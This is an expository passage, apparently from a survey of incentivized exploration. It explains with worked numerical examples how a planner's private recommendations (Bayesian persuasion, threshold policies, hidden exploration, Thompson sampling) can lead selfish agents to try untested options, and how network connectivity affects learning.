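In the running example, option 1 is known to give 1, and option 2 gives everyone an unknown amount between −5 and 5, with a mean of 0. Suppose that half of the agents also like a feature of option 2, which adds a fixed amount to their reward, while the other half dislike it and lose the same amount. Everyone knows each agent's taste. The table shows how much the average later agent gains from what earlier agents reveal about option 2.

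| Amount that taste adds or subtracts | Does anyone try option 2? | Average gain per later agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No | 0 |
| 1.5 | Yes | 0.66 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.25 |
| 6 | Yes | 0 |

With no difference in taste, nobody tries option 2. With a difference of 1.5, the agents who like option 2 try it, since they expect 1.5 from it and only 1 from option 1. They switch to option 1 if option 2 turns out to be bad, and the other agents switch to option 2 if it turns out to be very good. With a difference of 6, everyone has all the information they need about option 2, but it changes nobody's choice, because half would choose option 2 however bad it was and the other half would avoid it however good it was. In this example, a moderate difference in taste is better for learning than none or a very large one.

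The example simplifies by assuming that a single trial by an enthusiast tells everyone else exactly what they would get. Usually people have to work this out from the reports of people with different tastes. Suppose that enjoyment of a restaurant is a fixed amount plus a multiplier times the diner's fondness for spice, which runs from −1 to 1. If a diner at 0.8 reports 5 and a diner at 1.0 reports 6, the fixed amount must be 1 and the multiplier 5, so a diner at −0.4 can expect −1 and should stay away. If every diner so far had been at 1.0, people could learn from their reports only that the fixed amount and the multiplier add up to 6.

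Greedy behaviour can therefore succeed when rewards are a sum of the effects of visible features. Banihashem and colleagues credit the best-known results of this kind to Kannan et al. (2018), Bastani et al. (2021) and Raghavan et al. (2023). If the features vary enough from person to person, or small random variations keep disturbing them, regret grows at close to the lowest possible rate.

Both the variety and the simple sum matter. When reports are noisy, diners at 0.8 and 1.0 are so alike that it may take very many of them to separate the two amounts. If enjoyment doesn't rise steadily with fondness for spice, enthusiasts' reports may not help predict what other people would think. Variety also doesn't lead anyone to try an option that looks worse to everybody. In the table, a difference in taste of 0.5 would have left option 2 untried, just as no difference would.

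### People who hear from only a few others

A group whose members share everything can also abandon an option all at once, so the group might learn more if they shared less.

*Wisdom of Crowds vs. Groupthink* (Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, 2010) describes learners who see only their own results and those of their neighbours in a network. It cites Bala and Goyal's finding that, when such learners are myopic, only some patterns of communication ensure that the whole community ends up on the best option.

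A simple example shows what separation can achieve. An old treatment cures 50% of patients. A new one cures either 60% or 40%, and doctors initially believe there is a 75% chance that it is the better treatment. They use whichever treatment currently looks better, so they abandon the new one once its failures outnumber its cures by three.

If the new treatment is better, a laboratory working alone still has a 30% chance of giving up on it at some point. Fifty laboratories that treat patients in turn and share every result have the same chance of giving up, and they all do so together. But if three laboratories work separately, the chance that all three give up is 2.6%. In most cases, at least one continues and builds up the evidence that would convince the others.

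Separation helps only if the laboratories eventually compare results, since each laboratory still has a 30% chance of being wrong. It also means that more patients receive the new treatment if it is worse. Laboratories that share a record will give it to an average of 15 patients before they drop it, while three separate laboratories will give it to an average of 45 in total.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman made this trade-off well known with simulations published in 2007. His simulated researchers were myopic, started with different opinions and updated them on their own and their neighbours' results. Groups arranged in a ring settled on the better option more often than groups in which everybody saw everybody's results, because a run of unlucky results took longer to spread and somebody was usually still working on the neglected option. The ring groups also took longer to agree. In 2017,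 Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor found that the ring's advantage depends heavily on the simulation's parameters. It appears mainly when the problem is hard, with few researchers, little data and options that are almost equally good. In easier problems, a fully connected group is about as reliable and reaches the answer sooner.

In economic models with forward-looking agents, contact does harm for another reason: people who expect to learn from others explore less themselves. *Experimentation in Networks* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2024) studies agents, such as farmers trying a new crop, who see their neighbours' successes but not their efforts. If everyone sees everyone else, the whole group again explores only as much as one person would alone.

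If 100 farmers with the same costs, rewards and beliefs as the oil companies are all in contact, they share 6.9 years of trials, or 25 days each. In a very long line where each sees only two neighbours, each tries the crop for about 1.9 years. If the crop is good, somebody nearby will almost certainly find out, but the news spreads slowly. A farmer who has given up starts again after seeing a neighbour succeed, but takes another ten years on average to succeed, and the next farmer along learns nothing until then.

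Dense networks produce too little information, and sparse ones spread it too slowly. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn prove that in large random networks, welfare first rises and then falls as people have more contacts. Welfare is highest when people have many contacts who still make up only a tiny share of the population. They also cite Fetter and colleagues, who found that stricter rules on disclosing chemical mixtures led shale gas firms to learn more from one another and innovate less.

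Manso and Pourbabaee (2026), in *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge*, find a similar conflict in a two-period model. Suppose two people can each try a new idea that pays 1 if it succeeds and loses 0.5 if it fails. There is a 60% chance the idea is good, in which case it succeeds half the time. Otherwise it always fails. Not trying it pays 0. Before the second period, each person has some chance of seeing the other's result.

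When the chance of seeing each other's results is below two-thirds, both people try the idea in the first period. Above two-thirds, each would rather rely on the other, and only one tries it. At that point their combined expected reward falls from 0.10 to 0.075. More contact then raises it, but only back to 0.10 when they are certain to see each other's results.

These sudden drops matter less in larger groups, where one person giving up makes little difference. Manso and Pourbabaee show that, when people see only their direct contacts, the drops vanish as the population grows. More contact then never lowers the average reward, but beyond a certain point it may stop raising it, because people reduce their own exploration by just enough to cancel the benefit. In Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model, by contrast, too much contact is harmful even in a very large population. In both models, people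 explore less than a planner would want.

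## How can a recommendation lead a selfish person to explore?

A planner who cannot give orders still knows how earlier choices turned out, while agents do not. If the planner keeps these results private and only gives advice, an agent who hears "take option 2" can't tell whether option 1 has turned out badly or the planner just wants to learn about option 2. This doubt can be enough to make a selfish agent explore.

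### One planner and one agent

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies the problem when there is only one person to persuade. In its main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while a judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the outcome honestly.

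If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less precise investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people get this result. A judge who sees it thinks guilt and innocence are equally likely, which is just enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing exactly how the investigation works.

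A planner can use the same method to get someone to try an option. Suppose a familiar restaurant, option 1, is worth 4 with probability 75% and 0 otherwise, so its prior mean is 3. A new restaurant, option 2, has a prior mean of 2. Agent 1 has been to the familiar restaurant, so the planner knows its value, but agent 2 doesn't know it. Under full disclosure, agent 2 tries the new restaurant only if the familiar one is worth 0, which happens 25% of the time.

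Now suppose the planner recommends the new restaurant whenever the familiar one is worth 0, and also in a third of the cases where it is worth 4. In 100 cities with this problem, the planner recommends the new restaurant in 25 where the familiar one is bad and in 25 where it is good. An agent who receives this advice therefore expects 2 from the familiar restaurant, the same as from the new one, and has no reason to refuse. The chance that agent 2 tries the new restaurant doubles to 50%.

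Slivkins gives the general formula. Let option 1 be worth either a high value H or a low value L, let m1 and m2 be the two prior means, and let m2 lie between L and m1. The two options' values are independent. An agent told to take option 2 will do so only if they then expect no more than m2 from option 1. The planner does best when they expect exactly m2, and when it recommends option 1 only if that option is worth H. If P is the probability that the planner recommends option 2, what agents expect from option 1 after each kind of advice must average out to its prior mean:

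P × m2 + (1 − P) × H = m1

The highest possible chance of exploration is therefore (H − m1)/(H − m2), compared with only (H − m1)/(H − L) under full disclosure. Advice increases exploration most when option 2 looks almost as good as option 1. If the new restaurant's prior mean were 2.9 instead of 2, the planner could get agent 2 to try it 91% of the time. If it were 0.1, the planner could do so only 26% of the time, barely more often than under full disclosure.

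Agent 2 bears the loss from this exploration. Under full disclosure they would average 3.5, since they would get 4 in three-quarters of cases and expect 2 in the rest. With the planner's advice they average 3, the same as with no information. Exploration uses up the entire 0.5 that agent 2 could have gained from the planner's knowledge. Agent 2 does no worse by following the advice than by ignoring it, but would rather see the results.

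The method also requires *commitment*: the planner announces its policy in advance and keeps to it. If the planner wanted people to try the new restaurant and could decide what to recommend after seeing the result, it would recommend the new restaurant every time. Agents who realised this would learn nothing from the advice and would go to the familiar restaurant.

In this example, agent 2 is indifferent between the two restaurants. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) points out that the standard model assumes indifferent agents do as they are told. The planner can avoid relying on this assumption by recommending the new restaurant in slightly fewer than a third of the cases where the familiar one is good. Agent 2 then strictly prefers to obey, and the chance of exploration is only slightly below 50%.

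### Why a bare recommendation is enough

A planner could send more elaborate messages, such as star ratings or a selection of reviews, but these would achieve no more than naming an option. The planner can replace each message with the name of the option it would lead the agent to choose, and the agent will still choose that option. Suppose the agent would choose option 2 after seeing either three stars or four. If the planner instead recommends option 2 in both cases, the agent learns only that the rating would have been three or four. Option 2 looks at least as good as the alternatives in either case, so it also does on average, and the agent still chooses it.

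This argument is a version of the *revelation principle*, and it lets theorists search for the best policy among those that only give recommendations. But adding detail to a recommendation can stop an agent from following it. If the planner told agent 2 to try the new restaurant and added that the familiar one was worth 4, agent 2 would go to the familiar one.

A recommendation is *incentive-compatible* if an agent who knows the planner's policy, and assumes that earlier agents followed their advice, expects at least as much from the recommended option as from any other. With two options, the planner only has to check this for option 2, because the agent expects at least as much from option 1 before hearing any advice. That initial expectation averages over the two possible recommendations, so if an agent told to take option 2 is willing to do so, an agent told to take option 1 will be too.

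### How informed advice pays for exploration

Kremer and colleagues find the best policy for a queue of agents when payoffs are fixed. Each agent knows their place in the queue and gets a private recommendation, but sees no earlier choices or results. Agent 1 takes option 1, because the planner has nothing to tell them yet. Once somebody has tried option 2, the planner knows both values and recommends the better option to every later agent. The planner therefore only has to decide who should try option 2 first, and this depends on option 1's value.

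In the running example, option 1's value R1 lies between −1 and 5, and option 2's value R2 lies between −5 and 5. Under full disclosure, agent 2 tries option 2 only if R1 is below 0. The planner can instead recommend option 2 whenever R1 is at most 1. Agent 2 then infers that R1 is between −1 and 1, so its expected value is 0. This equals the prior mean of option 2, so agent 2 follows the recommendation. The chance that agent 2 tries option 2 rises from one in six to one in three.

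From agent 3 onwards, there is another possible reason for the advice "take option 2": an earlier agent may have tried it and found it better. An agent who gets this advice is weighing the chance of benefiting from someone else's trial against the chance of being the first to make one. They obey if

E[R2 − R1, if option 2 has already proved better] ≥ E[R1 − m2, if this agent is the first to try it]

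The left side is the gain from informed advice, and the right side is the loss from exploring. Each counts all other cases as zero, so it depends on both how likely the situation is and how much is at stake.

Each agent who might have tried option 2 makes it more likely that the planner knows both values, so the next agent has more to gain from following the recommendation and will accept a larger risk of being the explorer. The gain cannot grow this way when the planner has only one agent to persuade.

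### Why low results go to the earliest explorers

The planner should have early agents try option 2 when option 1 has done relatively badly. In those cases, an agent who explores gives up little and is more likely to find that option 2 is better.

For example, sending agent 2 to option 2 when R1 is between 3.95 and 4.05 adds as much to agent 2's expected loss as doing so when R1 is between 0.8 and 1.2. But R1 is four times as likely to fall in the lower range, where knowing option 2's value is worth an average of 0.8 to each later agent, compared with 0.05 in the higher range. Exploring in the lower range therefore gives later agents 64 times the expected benefit for the same expected loss to agent 2.

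Kremer and colleagues prove this with an exchange argument. If a policy assigns some high values of R1 to an early agent and some low ones to a later agent, the planner can swap them in amounts that leave the early agent's expected loss unchanged. Every agent in between gains because the planner is more likely to know both values, and the later agent gains too. So a policy that assigns values in that order cannot be optimal.

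An example from Chakarov and colleagues shows how much it matters which values of option 1 lead the planner to recommend option 2. Option 1 is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, and option 2 is worth 1 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise. Under full disclosure, agent 2 tries option 2 only if option 1 is worth less than 0.1. If the planner also recommends option 2 with some fixed probability at every higher value, agent 2 will follow the recommendation only if that probability is at most 1 in 81. This raises the total chance that agent 2 tries option 2 to only 11%. If the planner instead recommends option 2 whenever option 1 is worth up to 0.2, the chance is 20%.

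As before, exploration should happen as early as possible, so the planner gives each agent as much of it as they will accept.

### The thresholds in the running example

The best policy is therefore a list of rising thresholds. Agent 2 tries option 2 if R1 is at most i₂, agent 3 is the first to try it if R1 is between i₂ and i₃, and so on. With a very long queue, each threshold determines the next through the condition that gain equals loss:

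E[R2 − R1, if R1 ≤ iₜ and R2 > R1] = E[R1 − m2, if iₜ < R1 ≤ iₜ₊₁]

In the running example, the gain on the left is [216 − (5 − iₜ)³]/360 and the loss on the right is (iₜ₊₁² − iₜ²)/12. Setting them equal gives

iₜ₊₁² = iₜ² + [216 − (5 − iₜ)³]/30

The first threshold, i₂, is 1, so the next is the square root of 1 + 152/30, or about 2.46. If we calculate the remaining thresholds the same way, we find that agent 6 is the last who might need to explore.

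| Agent | Is the first to try option 2 if R1 is | Chance of this | If told "take option 2", chance of being the first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | up to 1 | 33% | 100% |
| 3 | 1 to 2.46 | 24% | 59% |
| 4 | 2.46 to 3.57 | 18% | 43% |
| 5 | 3.57 to 4.45 | 15% | 34% |
| 6 | above 4.45 | 9% | 23% |

Agent 3 follows a recommendation of option 2 even though they are then more likely than not to be the first to try it. On average, they lose 1.73 if they are first and gain 2.53 if they are not, and the larger gain makes up for its lower probability.

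In the published version of this example, Kremer and colleagues wrongly put agent 3's threshold at 3.23 and say that agent 4 covers all higher values. Their appendix counts the gain from informed advice whenever R1 is at most 1, but agent 3 gets that gain only if option 2 turned out to be better, which has a probability of one half. Correcting this halves the gain from 0.84 to 0.42 and lowers the threshold to 2.46. With a threshold of 3.23, agent 3 would lose about 0.68 on average by following advice to take option 2, and so would refuse. The mistake doesn't affect the general method.

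### How close advice comes to command

Agents 2 to 5 each average 2 under this policy, the same as if they had no information. Agent 6 averages 2.17, and everyone from agent 7 onwards gets the better option and averages 2.6. Under full disclosure, agent 2 would average 2.08 and every later agent 2.25. The policy therefore leaves agents 2 to 6 worse off than full disclosure would, but all later agents better off.

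In this example, recommendations work almost as well as orders. With 1,000 agents after agent 2, total expected regret is about 3.4 with recommendations, 3.2 if the planner can order agent 2 to try option 2, and 348 under full disclosure.

Kremer and colleagues prove that exploration always ends after a limited number of agents, however long the queue is. Covering all the values of R1 that remain after agent 2's share imposes a total expected loss of m1 − m2 on the explorers, which is 2 in the example. Agent 3 can bear a loss of α, their gain from informed advice, which is 0.42 in the example. Each later agent can bear at least as much until no values remain. The number of explorers needed after agent 2 is therefore at most (m1 − m2)/α, rounded up. In the example, this bound is five and the actual number is four.

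As printed, the theorem applies this bound to the last explorer's place in the queue, without adding the agents who come before agent 3. That would mean nobody after agent 4 explores, but agents 5 and 6 may have to. The corrected bound still doesn't depend on the length of the queue, so the total loss compared with the first best is bounded by a constant, and the average loss per agent shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of agents.

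In a short queue, the break-even rule also limits exploration, as it would for a planner who could give orders. With ten agents, agent 2's threshold is still 1. Agent 3 would be willing to explore for values of R1 up to 2.46, but only seven agents are left to benefit, so exploring is worthwhile only up to 2.39. Nobody tries option 2 if R1 is higher than that. A planner who could give orders would have agent 2 explore for any R1 up to 2.5. Agent 5 has to explore only if at least 35 people come after them, and agent 6 only if about 300 do.

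### When people do not know their place in the queue

People rarely know exactly how many others have gone before them. A driver may know only whether they are travelling before, during or after the rush hour. Kremer and colleagues model this by dividing the queue into blocks. Agents know which block they are in, but consider every place within it equally likely.

This makes exploration easier. The best policy asks only the first agent in each block to explore and gives the others informed advice. An agent told to take option 2 does not know whether they are the explorer or one of the agents who benefit, so the planner can set the whole block's gains against the first agent's loss.

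In the running example, suppose agent 1 knows their place in the order, but the next few agents cannot tell which of the places after it is theirs. The table shows when the planner can get agent 2 to try option 2.

| Agents who cannot tell their places apart | Agent 2 tries option 2 if R1 is |
| --- | --- |
| Only agent 2 | up to 1 |
| 2 and 3 | up to 2.80 |
| 2 to 4 | up to 3.91 |
| 2 to 5 | up to 4.75 |
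| 2 to 6 | any value |

With five such agents, agent 2 can always explore. Agent 2's expected loss is 2, while the other four gain 0.6 each, or 2.4 in total.

If agents know nothing about their place in the queue, the planner can achieve the first best. An agent who is equally likely to be in any place and who follows the advice expects the average reward of all agents, which the planner is trying to maximise. An agent who ignores advice to take option 2 takes option 1 whatever the planner says. The first-best policy must do at least as well on average as having everyone always take option 1, because the planner could have chosen that. So agents can't gain by ignoring the advice, and the same reasoning applies to advice to take option 1.

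Uncertainty about a much smaller part of the queue can be enough if the planner accepts an approximate guarantee. *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth, 2026) studies agents who know roughly where they are in the queue. Its results require their uncertainty to span more than about √T places. For example, a customer near number 113,495 must be unsure of their place by about 500 either way, whereas earlier results covered even a customer who knew their exact place.

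Ramalingam and colleagues argue that if a policy has low regret over every long enough stretch of the queue, its advice is close to the best available on average over the places where an agent might be. This must also be true separately for each recommendation. For example, agents told to take option 2 must not have been able to do much better on average by taking option 1. Agents can then expect to gain very little by disobeying, even if they disagree about how good the options are likely to be and the planner doesn't know what they believe. The argument assumes that agents think each option has a real chance of being clearly the best, and that they expect the options' average rewards to change only slowly, if at all.

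Kremer and colleagues point out that hiding people's places gives them a reason to spend time or money finding out where they are, because those who learn that they are early can refuse to explore. They can learn some of this without effort if a site displays the number of reviews for each hotel. A planner worried that people will try to find out their places can instead use the policy designed for agents who know them, but exploration will be slower.

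### When no advice can work

No recommendation can persuade a selfish agent to try option 2 if option 1 is certain to be worth more than option 2's prior mean. Suppose R1 lies between 1 and 3 and option 2's prior mean is still 0. Agent 2 knows that agent 1 took option 1 and got at least 1, so agent 2 expects more from option 1 whatever the planner says. Agent 3 can work this out, and so knows that nobody has tried option 2 and that the planner has learned nothing about it. Agent 3 therefore takes option 1 too, as does every later agent. Option 2 might be worth 5, but agents would recognize any recommendation to try it as a request to explore, because R1 is never low enough to make option 2 the better choice on prior information.

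Even a small chance that R1 is below 0 can be enough to make exploration possible. If R1 lay between −0.1 and 4.1, that chance would be only about 2%. Agent 2 could then explore only if R1 were at most 0.1, but agent 3 could gain from the resulting informed advice, and the thresholds would rise from there. By the same recursion, agent 8 would be the last explorer needed. If R1 lay between 0 and 4 instead, nobody would ever explore. This sharp difference depends on agents knowing the range exactly and calculating as carefully as the planner.

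Slivkins extends the condition to options whose values are related. For a planner to get option 2 tried, some possible set of results from option 1 must make option 2 look better than option 1. Suppose that two restaurants have the same owner, and that the second is worth the same as the first plus an unrelated amount that averages −1. A bad meal at the first lowers expectations of both equally, so the second always looks worse by 1. The first person the planner advised to try the second restaurant would refuse, because they would know that all the evidence so far came from the first and could not favour the second. Slivkins also shows that the condition is sufficient, so some policy can get option 2 tried whenever option 1's results could make option 2 look better.

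### More than two options

Finding the best policy is harder with more than two options, because an agent told to take option 3 can compare it with option 2 as well as option 1. Cohen and Mansour (2019), in *Optimal Algorithm for Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Exploration*, solve the problem for any number of options, but only for a narrow set of payoffs. Every option is worth either −1 or 1, except the one with the highest prior mean, which can also be worth 0 or, in a second version, anything between −1 and 1.

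If every option were worth either −1 or 1, selfish agents would keep trying new options on their own until they found one worth 1, because an untested option can't be worse than one known to be worth −1. But if option 1 turns out to be worth 0 and the others have prior means below 0, selfish agents stay with option 1, even though another option might be worth 1.

For example, suppose that option 1 is worth 1 with probability 30%, 0 with probability 60% and −1 with probability 10%. Option 2 is worth 1 with probability 40% and −1 otherwise, and option 3 is worth 1 with probability 30% and −1 otherwise. The prior means of options 2 and 3 are therefore −0.2 and −0.4.

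If option 1 is worth −1, agent 2 gains 0.8 on average by switching to option 2. This happens 10% of the time, so it adds 0.08 to their expected gain. If option 1 is worth 0, agent 2 loses 0.2 on average by trying option 2. The planner can therefore send agent 2 to explore with a total probability of 0.08/0.2, or 40%. Option 1 is worth 0 in 60% of cases, so agent 2 explores option 2 in two-thirds of those cases and agent 3 explores it in the rest. If option 2 is worth −1, then agent 3, 4 or 5 tries option 3.

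Cohen and Mansour have the planner draw one random number between 0 and 1 at the start and use it to choose the explorer for every option. If the planner drew a separate number for each option, agent 3 in the example might be chosen to explore both option 2 and option 3. Instead, agent 2 explores option 2 if the single number is below 2/3, and agent 3 does so otherwise. Agent 3 explores option 3 only if the number is below 1/4, in which case agent 2 has already tried option 2.

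Cohen and Mansour prove that the best policy always tries the options in order of their prior means, and finishes with one before starting the next. With enough agents, it gives the highest total reward of any incentive-compatible policy and completes exploration soonest. They leave open what the best policy is when every option can take many values. In that case, an agent told to take option 3 may know that options 1 and 2 are both very likely to be worth more than option 3's prior mean. The policy's gains and losses might balance when the agent compares option 3 with option 1, but the agent could still prefer option 2.

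## Does the method survive noisy results and many options?

In the best policy for fixed payoffs, at most one person tries option 2 for the planner's benefit, because one trial shows exactly what that option is worth. If payoffs vary between trials, the planner needs many explorers and has to persuade each of them while its own evidence is still uncertain.

### Blocks in place of single agents

Kremer and colleagues extend their policy to noisy rewards by treating a large block of agents as they previously treated one agent. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Everyone in a block gets the same recommendation:

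1. The first block takes option 1, and the planner records its average reward.
2. The planner compares this average with a list of rising thresholds. If it is below the first threshold, the second block tries option 2. If it is between the first and second thresholds, the third block does, and so on.
3. Once a block has tried option 2, the planner recommends the option with the higher recorded average to everyone else.

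As before, each threshold balances a block's expected gain from informed advice against its expected loss from exploring. The planner never updates its average for option 1, even though later blocks produce more results.

With T agents in total, each block contains T^(2/3) ln T agents. The average reward in a block is within T^(−1/3) of the option's true average with probability at least 1 − 2/T². Exploration uses a number of blocks that depends only on the prior, which lowers the average reward per agent by order ln T / T^(1/3) compared with always taking the better option. The planner may also confuse two options whose true averages differ by about T^(−1/3), which adds a loss of about that size. Larger errors are rare enough to add at most about 1/T. The total average loss per agent is therefore of order ln T / T^(1/3).

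This loss shrinks to zero as the number of agents grows, but slowly. With a million agents, each block contains about 138,000 people, so there are only seven full blocks. If exploration took as many steps as in the running example, the first six blocks would use up 83% of the queue. With a billion agents, each block would be about 2% of the queue.

The block policy's total regret is of order T^(2/3) ln T, only slightly worse than that of explore-first when agents have to obey. Like explore-first, it has the weakness of fixing the number of trials in advance.

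### Hiding a few explorers among many informed agents

Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, show how a planner can use faster learning methods and still have agents follow its advice. Their technique is called *hidden exploration*. A simplified version in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* works as follows:

1. The planner recommends option 1 to a fixed number of agents at the start.
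2. For each later agent, with a small probability e, the planner recommends whatever a learning algorithm chooses, and gives the algorithm the result.
3. Otherwise, the planner recommends the option that looks best on the results from step 1 and from earlier explorers.

The planner can use any standard learning algorithm, such as adaptive elimination. The algorithm runs as if the explorers were the only agents in the queue. Agents know e, but not whether they are explorers themselves.

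To find how large e can be, let G be how much more the planner expects from option 2 than from option 1, given its results so far. Agents don't see G, but they know how likely each value is. Let F be the average of G with negative values counted as zero, and let d be the difference between the two options' prior means.

An agent told to take option 2 doesn't know whether the planner is exploiting or exploring. If it is exploiting, it recommends option 2 only when G is positive, which contributes (1 − e)F to the agent's expected gain. If it is exploring, the agent loses most when the algorithm chooses option 2 only if G is negative. The average of G over all cases must equal −d, because the planner can't expect its estimates to move in a particular direction. The positive cases contribute F to that average, so the negative ones contribute −(F + d). The agent's expected loss from exploration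 is therefore at most e(F + d).

The agent follows the advice if (1 − e)F ≥ e(F + d), which gives

e ≤ F / (2F + d)

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so F and d are at most 1 and the denominator is at most 3. The simpler condition e ≤ F/3 is therefore sufficient.

A value of e that works for the first explorer also works for all later ones. More results can only improve the planner's choice between the options, so F never falls.

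### How many explorers an agent will tolerate

Suppose option 1's true average was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the planner has since learned it from many trials. Option 2 is untried, and its true average is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.8. The prior means are 0.5 and 0.4, so d is 0.1. Option 2 looks better if option 1's average is below 0.4, which happens 40% of the time. The advantage is then 0.2 on average, so F is 0.08.

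| Condition | Largest e | What it allows for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F/3 | 2.7% | Any learning algorithm and any difference in prior means |
| F/(2F + d) | 31% | Any learning algorithm, given the actual difference of 0.1 |
| F/(F + d) | 44% | An algorithm that always chooses option 2 |

At an exploration rate of 31%, an agent told to take option 2 has, in the worst case, a 60% chance of getting informed advice and gaining 0.2, and a 40% chance of exploring and losing 0.3, for an expected gain of exactly zero. At 2.7%, the same agent would expect to gain 0.18 by following the advice. The 2.7% figure comes from a formula that is easy to use but very cautious, and agents would still follow advice at higher rates. To get 10,000 explorers, the planner needs about 32,500 agents at 31% and 375,000 at 2.7%.

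The last row applies when the planner is collecting its first results for option 2. An explorer then loses only d on average, because option 2 is sometimes the better choice. Mansour and colleagues divide the queue into phases and send one randomly chosen agent in each phase to explore. For these first results, a phase must contain at least 1 + d/F agents, which is 2.25 here, so one agent in three can explore.

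Hidden exploration is less efficient than the thresholds in the previous section because it doesn't favour cases where option 1 has done badly. Even with e at 44%, an agent in this example takes option 2 only 67% of the time. A planner who recommended option 2 whenever option 1's average was at most 0.8 could raise this to 80%. However, the planner can repeat hidden exploration for as long as it needs more results.

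### What persuasion costs in regret

Suppose the learning algorithm has regret of order √n after n agents, which is the best possible worst-case rate. About eT agents explore, so their average regret is of order 1/√(eT). Everyone else does at least as well on average, because the planner gives them the option that looks best on the same evidence. Total regret is therefore at most of order √(T/e), plus the regret from the initial trials of option 1.

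The rate is still √T, as it would be if agents had to obey, but the bound is larger by a factor of 1/√e. In the example, this factor is 1.8 if e is 31% and 6.1 if e is 2.7%.

These guarantees hold on average over the prior. Mansour and colleagues also give a version of adaptive elimination whose guarantee holds for every possible pair of true averages. If one option is clearly better, this version's regret grows only with the logarithm of T. The planner needs only a rough idea of the prior to use it.

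Because hidden exploration works with any learning algorithm, the planner can also learn things that agents have no interest in finding out, such as which of several treatments is worst, so that a regulator can ban it. Mansour and colleagues suggest that the technique might one day help medical trials recruit patients, though they call their model highly idealised. To their knowledge, researchers do not have to tell patients how others in an ongoing trial are doing, and many think that doing so would threaten the trial's validity. Paying volunteers can attract mainly poorer patients, which makes the results less representative.

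### When persuasion is impossible

Hidden exploration works if and only if F is above zero, meaning that some possible results for option 1 would make option 2 look better. This is the same condition on the prior as before, but when rewards are noisy, meeting it may take several results.

Suppose agents expect option 1 to succeed 60% of the time, as if they had already seen it succeed six times and fail four times. They expect option 2 to succeed 50% of the time. If option 1 then fails three times in a row, its estimated success rate falls to 6/13, or 46%, and option 2 looks better. Three initial trials are therefore enough to make some hidden exploration possible.

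Suppose agents are certain that option 1 succeeds at least 55% of the time. Even a thousand failures in a row could not bring their estimate below 55%, so no policy can get anyone to try option 2. As with fixed payoffs, each agent can work out that everyone before them refused option 2, so the planner's advice can't reflect any results for it. Mansour and colleagues prove that, when the two options' values are related, the condition is necessary only for policies whose advice agents strictly prefer to follow.

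### Why strong beliefs slow exploration down

Even when persuasion is possible, it may be extremely slow. The table uses the same prior means of 60% and 50% but varies how firmly agents hold their belief about option 1. It shows the largest e allowed by F/(2F + d) if the planner has learned option 1's true success rate exactly and nobody has tried option 2.

| Weight of the belief about option 1, in past results | Largest e |
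| --- | --- |
| 10 | 16% |
| 50 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 0.4% |
| 200 | 0.02% |

If agents are very sure that option 1 is good, they think the planner is unlikely to have found it bad, so advice to take option 2 looks like a request to explore. Doubling the weight from 100 to 200 makes the largest e about 17 times smaller.

Sellke and Slivkins (2020), in *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration*, avoid much of this problem by increasing the amount of exploration over time. Let p be the probability that an earlier agent has explored option 2. If one has, the planner can give informed advice that brings an agent an expected gain of at least some amount λ. This contributes pλ to an agent's expected gain from following a recommendation of option 2. The first agent to explore loses at most 1, so the planner can add pλ to the probability of exploration without making its advice unattractive. The probability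 therefore grows by a factor of 1 + λ in each phase.

For example, suppose the belief about option 1 has a weight of 100, and option 2's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The algorithm starts from the possibility that option 1's first 21 trials all fail. Agents think this has a chance of about one in 18 million. With the cautious constants in Sellke and Slivkins's proof, the initial probability of exploring is about one in two billion, but it grows by 0.8% per phase and reaches 100% after about 2,700 phases. The planner then has results for option 2, no matter how well option 1 has done.

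### Thompson sampling after a warm-up

Sellke and Slivkins also show that once the planner has enough results for every option, it can use *Thompson sampling*, a bandit algorithm from 1933, without modification. The algorithm randomly draws a set of averages for the options, according to how likely each set is given the evidence, and recommends the option with the highest average in that draw. It therefore recommends each option with the probability that that option is the best.

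This fails without any results. In the earlier example, where the average is between 0 and 1 for option 1 and between 0 and 0.8 for option 2, option 2 is better with a probability of 40%, so Thompson sampling would recommend it to the first agent 40% of the time. But the recommendation would reflect only a random draw, so the agent would still expect 0.5 from option 1 and 0.4 from option 2, and would refuse to take option 2.

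The planner therefore needs a warm-up, in which it collects a fixed number of results for each option by some other method, such as the one in the previous subsection. The number needed per option is at most of order

(1/g²) × ln(1/b)

Here b is the lowest probability any option has of being the best, and g is the smallest average advantage any option has over another, counting cases where it is worse as zero. In the example, g is 0.107 and b is 0.4, which gives about 80 times a constant that the paper doesn't specify. The length of the queue doesn't affect this number.

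If the planner knew the true averages, Thompson sampling would always recommend the better option, and an agent told to take option 2 would gain 0.27 on average. With n results for each option, the planner's estimates have errors of order 1/√n. When these errors are small enough compared with the gain, following the advice is an agent's best choice.

Later agents then have at least as much reason to follow the planner's advice, because more results can only make the planner's draws more informative on average. For the same reason, Thompson sampling needs no warm-up if all the prior means are equal, since the first agent is then indifferent between the options.

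The planner must decide in advance when the warm-up ends. If it switched to Thompson sampling as soon as it had enough results, agents could infer from the timing how well the options had done, and they might then reject the advice.

### The price of incentives

Sellke and Slivkins call the loss from having to persuade agents instead of ordering them the *price of incentivizing exploration*. With hidden exploration, incentives can multiply regret by a factor that depends on the prior, however long the queue is. With Thompson sampling, the planner incurs this loss only during the warm-up. For K options, regret is at most of order √(KT), as it would be without incentives, plus the length of the warm-up. The warm-up hardly matters in a long enough queue, but it can be very long.

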